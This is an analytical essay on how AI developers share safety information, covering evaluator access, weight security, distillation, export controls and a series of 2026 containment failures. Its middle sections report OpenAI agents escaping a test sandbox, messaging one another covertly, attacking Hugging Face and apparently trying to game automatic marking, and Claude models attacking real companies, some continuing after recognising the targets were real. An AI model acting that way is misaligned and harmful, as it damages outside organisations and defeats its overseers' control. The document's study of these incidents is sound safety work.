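AI labs have reason to fear lawsuits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and over other alleged failures. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

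Refusing warnings is a poor defence, though, because attackers may find the flaw anyway. A company that repairs the flaw promptly can use the record of the warning to show that it acted responsibly. Flaws that nobody knows how to repair completely, which probably include many jailbreaks, are more difficult. A company that knows of one has to withdraw a profitable model, restrict it, or keep offering it with a record showing that it knew the risk.

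The forum's 2026 brief proposes keeping the exchange of warnings separate from mandatory incident reports, so that telling a competitor about a flaw doesn't by itself create a duty to tell a regulator. Meserole also wants the government to clarify when it might have to disclose what companies tell it voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shielded companies from certain lawsuits over sharing information about ordinary cyber threats, but it was written for computer networks and did not excuse a company for leaving its own product unsafe. The Banks-Schiff bill, as Bloomberg described it, deals with antitrust claims and would not stop an injured user from suing.

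Companies seldom cite embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, but it can affect what they let others publish. When METR (2026) reported its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the post. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but the reason for requiring a communications team's approval is less obvious.

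Embarrassment is the weakest of these reasons for keeping results from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both survived publishing criticism of each other's models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject, and Anthropic later gave METR much greater access. Some newer contracts let a company remove confidential details but not findings it dislikes. Companies can agree to such terms without a statute.

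### Evaluators who work for several companies

Independent evaluators can take a method from one company to another, even if the companies would not show each other their models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given early versions of o3 to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), and the American and British government institutes. An evaluator that uses the same method at two companies can also compare them.

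In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about the risk of agents deliberately causing harm inside a company. METR gave each company a private report and then published a joint one. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. This arrangement avoided much of the difficulty of the OpenAI-Anthropic exercise because no company had to open its unreleased models to a competitor.

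Evaluators also learn from the companies they test. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. An evaluator who has learned how one developer gets the best performance from an agent will probably be better at testing another developer's agents.

A contract can more easily stop a researcher from sharing documents than from using what she has learned. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to closely restricted within the organisation, partly to prevent leaks in conversation. If a METR researcher found a jailbreak at OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement, she normally could not tell Anthropic, even if she suspected that Claude had the same flaw, but she could still look for that sort of flaw when she tested Claude. OpenAI could share the jailbreak itself through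 the Frontier Model Forum.

Publication spreads methods more widely. In May 2026 OpenAI published its lessons on outside testing in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is just as useful to other developers. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions. A developer in Shanghai planning a similar survey could avoid those mistakes without speaking to either organisation.

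### Evaluators inside the companies

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

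On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding evaluators permanently, with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic set out in October. Evaluators in the first tier make narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

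OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | Work | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with office space, company computers and access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; can publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
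| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in a risk report | First tier, so Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and employees; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Versions of the model and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within it |
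| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, tests and researchers; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study of models' internal workings during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; will also publish some findings |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but points out that they are short, that OpenAI limits whom assessors can talk to, and that none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so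 readers should at least learn what it could not check.

The choice of evaluator also matters. Anthropic's first evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which other evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

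Embedding evaluators in a company helps share practice mainly because they can watch staff choose what to test, argue over an odd result and decide whether a fix is good enough. Written methods capture little of this. Someone who had been embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI could become one of the best teachers of red-teaming in the industry.

The companies worry about this kind of movement. Reuters reported that they had discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, and having company employees watch the evaluators work. METR now has agreements with both companies, so they have evidently not applied such a ban to whole organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cool-off periods among its protocols. A long break between assignments protects secrets, but the evaluator's knowledge of current models will be out of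 date when it ends. It would be less wasteful to keep each evaluator at one company for a time while their employer combines general lessons from several companies into a method that reveals no company's secrets.

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) that they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

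The White House accord of September 2026 may bring in more companies, since its signatories include xAI and Nvidia, which are outside the Frontier Model Forum. The signatories agreed to consult regularly on common standards and best practices, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in December that they had also agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, so xAI could learn from the consultations of a better way to test its safeguards and still decide not to use it.

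## Securing models, access and test environments

Even a developer that ignores its competitors' advice on testing has to prevent theft of its model's weights, decide who may use the model and for what, and keep the model from escaping its test environment into other people's computers. In 2026, containment failed in tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### Five levels of protection for weights

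Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one, because a thief who has the weights pays only to run it. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. It defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. The measures below are examples, and every level needs many more.

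| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Two-step login for every account that can reach the weights |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Encryption of the weights in storage and in transit |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | An interface that lets staff run the model without copying the weights |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Chips that keep the weights encrypted while the model runs |
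| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A physical limit on how much data can leave the system that holds the weights |

The level 3 interface suits most staff, who need to run the model but rarely need to read its weights. Weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The level 5 limit works because a leading model's weights take up terabytes. If the system can send out only ten gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy one terabyte, which gives the developer time to notice.

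Publishing such levels doesn't help a thief much, because a developer can meet a public standard and keep its own configuration secret. Makers of cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold secret keys, already work this way. The international standard ISO/IEC 19790 sets four security levels for these modules, and at the higher levels a module must erase its keys if someone opens it. The American standard, FIPS 140-3, and its Chinese counterpart both draw on the international one, so the two countries have similar rules for protecting keys they keep secret from each other.

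AI developers would find it harder than makers of cryptographic modules to prove that they meet a standard. A laboratory can attack a module for weeks and then certify that version, but a data centre keeps changing, and OpenAI warns that several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. American and Chinese companies would also be very unlikely to let inspectors from the other country attack their data centres to check. Each country could therefore adopt the other's standard and still lack trustworthy evidence that the other meets it.

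Work on the highest level has continued since 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States, and warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, the same defences will stop fewer attackers each year, and a developer that reached level 3 in 2024 and has not changed its defences since may no longer meet it.

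Like weights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems are worth stealing, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) defines five similar levels for them. They are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an engineer can give some of them away in a brief conversation. This complicates any exchange about security, because an American expert who visited Shanghai to explain how to protect weights would also know a good deal about how her employer trains its models.

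A state may also want its rival's model weights to be poorly protected. American intelligence agencies might want to copy a Chinese model to find out what it can do, and strong protection would stop them as well as criminals. Strong protection would also help the rival keep a lead or hide a dangerous model. Chinese officials have the same reasons to want weak protection in the United States. Coded locks on nuclear weapons did not create this conflict, because the United States did not want to fire Soviet missiles.

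But a criminal group that stole a Chinese model could use it against American hospitals. Both governments might therefore accept an exchange of security measures up to about level 3, which stop criminals and insiders but probably not the best state agencies. This would reduce the danger from thieves that neither government controls, while barely changing what each side's spies could steal.

None of this applies to a model whose weights are already public. As RAND points out, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it.

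### Who may use a model, and for what

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, monitor their requests, and reserve the riskiest capabilities for people who pass a stricter check. Tiered access is especially useful for cyber work, because defenders looking for flaws to fix make much the same requests as attackers.

In 2026, Anthropic tiered access by model, offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos to organisations in Project Glasswing. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. Individuals can verify their identity to get fewer refusals on security work, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only tier.

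A Chinese company could copy this design for its own hosted service, but it would need its own way of deciding whom to trust. An American developer can look up an American hospital in public records, call its security team and sue it for breaking the terms, but would struggle to do the same with a hospital in Chengdu. Governments can also overrule a developer's choice, as the US government did in June 2026 when it limited foreign access to Anthropic's models.

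Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce attacks by AI agents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its assigned task. In early experiments, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product cut the rate to under 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. However, OpenAI produced these results itself, after an embarrassing failure. The results also apply to models that stray from their task, not to users who want an attack and can write different instructions.

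People who download an open-weight model can leave out all of these outer layers, so its developer has to rely on two main safeguards inside the model: training it to refuse harmful requests and keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. Training a model to refuse is cheap and works against casual misuse. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added after the main training had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of further training intended to undo them.

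O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, making them more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added later. The filtering did not reduce unrelated abilities.

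That is the best public evidence that a safeguard can keep working after a model's weights are released, but it doesn't show that the protection lasts. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a single high-end AI chip could run that attack on a model of this size in under a day. An attacker with more or better text, or more patience, might get further. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

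Filtering training data probably works better for limiting dangerous capabilities in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good coding assistant, but a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what is needed to attack software.

The method itself transfers easily, because a Chinese developer can apply it to its own training data without access to anyone else's model. The developer could also use part of tiered release by offering a new model only as a hosted service for a few months, watching how people misuse it, and then deciding whether to publish the weights. It would risk a competitor publishing a similar model in the meantime.

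The American companies have a commercial interest in this subject as well as a safety one. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that developers of closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics of that scrutiny included David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration. The companies may still be right about the risk, but a Chinese developer has reason to examine their advice carefully before following it.

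### A shared defence against distillation

A competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Developers distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and some let customers distill them to build products that don't compete with the developer's. Developers object when a competitor poses as an ordinary customer, collects the model's answers and trains a substitute on them.

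On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a shorter version of the Bloomberg story, adds that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. OpenAI also pointed to a memo that accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment.

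The companies have not published how they detect distillation, but sharing information with each other can help them do it. For example, someone might open hundreds of accounts with Anthropic to collect answers on subjects from law to programming. If Anthropic closes the accounts, the same person can go to Google the next day. Google will notice sooner if Anthropic has told it what the accounts had in common.

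The companies have a strong commercial motive for sharing. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to an anonymous source in the Bloomberg story. The story doesn't explain how they reached that estimate. The safety argument is that a student model can acquire the teacher's skills without its safeguards, since whoever trains the student chooses which answers to use. A company that cared only about profit would behave much the same, so the sharing is weak evidence of how far safety motivates these companies.

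The forum's members use one agreement both to warn one another about jailbreaks and to catch Chinese competitors distilling their models. A Chinese developer could benefit from the jailbreak warnings, but if it also saw how members detect distillation, it could evade detection or help someone else do so. The members would have to separate the two kinds of information before they could admit a Chinese company to any part of the exchange.

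### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Containing a model differs from protecting it against theft because the attacker is the model itself, which is already inside the developer's systems. Containment is hardest during cyber evaluations, when testers remove the usual safeguards and tell the model to break into something.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. The models could reach a server that supplied approved software. From 8 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they used previously unknown flaws in that server to get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

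The agents were also supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI and METR give different explanations for why the agents attacked a real company. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked. Many agents could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they believed the marking system would check how they had got it. On METR's account, they attacked the company to get round this check, which METR understands OpenAI had not built.

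Tasks that no model has ever solved played a large part. They made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of them probably can't be solved at all. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked.

Testers need long runs to get trustworthy results, but long runs also give a model more time to escape the test environment. An institute that adopts a demanding test from another institute therefore needs to adopt its containment measures too. A small institute that can pay for the tokens but not for engineers to monitor the run would do better to use an easier test.

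OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- On about 26 May, a team inside the company saw an agent using the messages and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the cyber evaluation, and those on call advised that the run could continue.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the software server. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Agents got online by another route the day after that.
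- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in, but as a customer worried about its own data. It didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to notice or act on several warnings before the breach. The evidence comes from OpenAI because the outside investigators were not assigned to examine the company's response. OpenAI has little reason to invent such mistakes, so its account of them is probably reliable, though it may omit others.

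OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Another developer could adopt this rule without any of OpenAI's software. The rule also addresses the problem of 27 June, when people decided to carry on even though the tool had worked.

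### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and had found all the incidents by the end of the next day. In six of the runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest case was in April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

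Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, so the models could reach the internet without having to escape.

The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, took login details and several hundred rows of data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had considered that this might be the real internet, but then convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour encouraging but cautions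 that three unplanned incidents are not an experiment.

Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says that it notified all the affected developers in late July, and more cases followed.

| Developer and test | How the models got online | What they reached | When the developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its own test | Exploited flaws in a software server | Parts of Hugging Face and accounts with other services | 21 July |
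| Anthropic, with Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | A website with the same name as the fictional target | Early August |
| Meta, with Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Another company's system | August |
| Google, with Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | Three companies' systems | September |

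The details of OpenAI's second case come from a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system* reports that Meta confirmed its case to the BBC. Google's models guessed passwords in May. In TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google says the models stopped in all three instances.

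### Why containment failures are worth sharing

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months, and Anthropic's message to Irregular may well have led to the discovery of the others. Few exchanges of safety information have produced results so quickly. The review also took fairly little effort, since Anthropic already had the records and went through them in about two days.

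The useful lessons contain almost nothing that a competitor or a rival state could exploit. Before starting a test, testers should try to reach the internet from inside it instead of relying on the contractor's word that it is isolated. They should also check that no invented company shares its name with a real one, tell the model which systems it may attack, remove impossible tasks where they can, and monitor the run live. A developer in Hangzhou could read Anthropic's post and adopt these practices the same week. Other countries would benefit too, because an agent that escapes a Chinese test can break into an American company.

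Only the technical details need to wait. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product that other companies use, and anyone who learned of them early could have attacked those companies. OpenAI told the product's maker, JFrog, about one flaw on 6 July and worked with it on repairs before publishing its full report in late August. OpenAI could have sent other developers a brief warning without technical details straight away.

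Applying the lessons takes more than knowing them. A developer that doesn't keep complete records of its tests can't search them afterwards, and one without security engineers may not recognise what it finds. OpenAI let the run continue on 27 June even though it had the records, tools and engineers.

Fear of blame is a bigger obstacle to sharing than secrecy. METR admits that when it wrote about Hugging Face, it worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. It says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Routine reporting would reduce the fear of blame, because monthly reports would attract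 less attention than a one-off admission.

### One contractor, four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI compete with one another and run their own security teams, but all four used the same vendor, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the cases at all four companies were part of the same issue. Constantin argues that the cases were mostly the result of one supplier's badly configured test, though they had looked like four developers losing control of four models.

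That account fairly describes how the models got online, but it doesn't cover Hugging Face, where the agents got out on their own, and it can't explain why some models stopped when they reached a real target and others didn't. Digital Trends also cites separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online 19 times across 122 runs. A better-run supplier would have prevented the break-ins in its own tests, but the models would still attack real systems in some circumstances.

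Irregular did not lack expertise. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights. Knowing how to protect a model from intruders evidently doesn't guarantee success at containing the model itself.

Contractors and evaluators who work for several companies can spread mistakes as easily as good practice. Each developer saw only its own tests, so only Irregular was in a position to notice the pattern across all four. According to Anthropic, Irregular didn't know about the open connection until Anthropic's review. An ecosystem that used different contractors would have avoided this fault, though it would presumably have had others.

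A flaw in how Inspect, Britain's testing platform, isolates AI agents could affect every institute that shares the software. The institutes could keep using Inspect and each test its isolation independently, using a method that Inspect's developers didn't write.

A shared supplier also needs to warn all its customers at once and let others learn from the mistake. Irregular seems to have warned its customers reasonably well once it knew. But the public accounts came out company by company over seven weeks, and a developer or institute that wasn't a customer had to work out what had gone wrong from them.

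Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* leaves out a good deal. It acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few interactions and that some models then took offensive action in the real world. An expert quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, objected that the post gave no dates, named nobody responsible for the repairs and offered no way for outsiders to verify them. Irregular told the site that it would publish an open white paper on evaluation security, including standards for internet access during tests, but did not say when. If the paper describes the fault precisely enough for others to test for it, it could be more useful to an institute in Beijing or Nairobi than the tests Irregular sells.

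## Classification, export controls and disclosure laws

If Irregular publishes its white paper, an engineer in Beijing can read it without anyone breaking American law. But a phone call from Irregular explaining the same material to her before publication could count as an export.

Developers also withhold much that they could legally share. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits proprietary information, material that could help attackers and unfinished analysis. Anthropic could share the full version with an American competitor under a contract. But it cannot decide for itself to share information the government has classified, and it may need a licence to send some technical information abroad.

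### Nuclear secrets in a model test

Only people who know how nuclear weapons work can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one, and much of what they know is secret. The US government reads the Atomic Energy Act as restricting information about weapon design from the moment anyone, including a private company, produces it. A developer that wrote its own hard test questions could therefore hold secrets it had no clearance for.

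Anthropic left the testing of Claude on nuclear weapons questions to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes the agency's early tests. A month before that report, President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Even grading such a test is sensitive, because an official who tells a company that its model got a weapons question right has confirmed the answer. The company may therefore learn only that its model has a weakness in some area.

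In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier that partly gets around this problem, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The program sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones.

According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then drew up a list of signs that distinguish conversations about building weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build the classifier. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process.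 Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to show the government its users' conversations.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the prompts must therefore have concerned weapons, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. With only about 80 harmless prompts, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still flag none of them about one time in eleven. Once in use, the classifier wrongly flagged discussions of news from the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared with a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together. It also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

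Anthropic can now run the classifier and act on its results without the NNSA. But it would struggle to update the classifier or settle a borderline case, because it never received the knowledge behind the list.

The procedure for building the classifier is easier to share because it contains no secrets. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. China has its own weapons laboratories and AI developers, which could follow the same steps without an American list. Giving a rival the finished classifier would be riskier, because someone with a copy could run hundreds of thousands of questions through it and infer from the flags roughly what the NNSA worries about.

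### Whether biology could follow

Anthropic says others can repeat the partnership in different national security fields. In biology, a government could contribute what it knows from defence research and from intelligence about would-be attackers, and check a developer's labels on artificial prompts as the NNSA did.

Biology fits the model less well. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government produces or controls, and no law makes dangerous biological information secret from the start. Much of it is in journals and university laboratories, so no agency has the NNSA's authority to decide what must be kept secret. Harmless and harmful questions are also harder to tell apart, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may both ask why a virus won't grow. People also ask about biology far more often than about warheads. If users had a million harmless conversations about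 biology a day, a 3% error rate would flag 30,000 of them.

Developers already run biological filters without a secret list. A government would probably help most by covering only the few subjects on which it knows something that outside scientists don't.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

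The regulations do not cover published information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. A lab may therefore post a paper or a testing tool for anyone to download, including people in China. The regulations also exclude the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish.

Unpublished technical information is subject to US export regulations, but exporting it often doesn't require a licence. Whether it does depends on what the information is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The recipient can matter more than the content. For example, BIS added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025, so American companies need a licence to send it anything the regulations cover.

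Explaining controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if the conversation takes place in San Francisco. The regulations treat it as an export to the listener's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so the same briefing can be an export to Britain for one colleague and to China for another. A colleague with permanent residence in the United States doesn't count as foreign.

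Export controls apply to a conversation only if it reveals controlled technology. BIS said in 2016 that seeing an item briefly may not be enough. The rule for foreign nationals in the United States also covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. A visiting foreign researcher may therefore be allowed to run a controlled program but not to read its source code.

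### Whether weights are controlled

In January 2025 BIS created an export control on the weights of closed models whose training took at least 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Published weights were exempt, as was any closed model trained with less computing than the most powerful open model. BIS believed that no existing model met the test.

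The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned exporters that they still faced some legal risk because the government has five years to bring a case. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), BIS formally rescinded the rule through a new one, released on 16 November 2026 and scheduled for publication three days later.

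No export control is now written specifically for model weights. But according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, so the general rules on recipients and uses still apply. A lab could probably send its weights to an ordinary British company without a licence, but not to Z.ai.

The November rule mostly concerns chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An evaluation takes far fewer, so the rule would probably not stop a Chinese institute from renting enough computing power abroad to test a model.

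### Eighteen days without Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

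Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in specified countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that fear, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner.

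The letter gave Anthropic no details of the threat. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps attached to the interim-control power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

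More basically, using a closed model may not count as an export at all. The user receives answers, but not the weights or code. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. The government could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

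Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. Lutnick's letter restricted whole models, but this argument could cover only some of their answers. It could apply to an answer containing a working exploit, but hardly to one about tax law.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), but in mid-November it was still a proposal (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never decide the question.

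Commerce withdrew the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June it let approved American organisations use Mythos 5, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It didn't mention Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the less dangerous model. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce dropped the requirement for both models, but kept the right to reimpose it if Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane describes the terms of those commitments as undisclosed. The limits on foreign access to Mythos 5 that continued into July therefore seem to have rested on an arrangement between Anthropic and the government.

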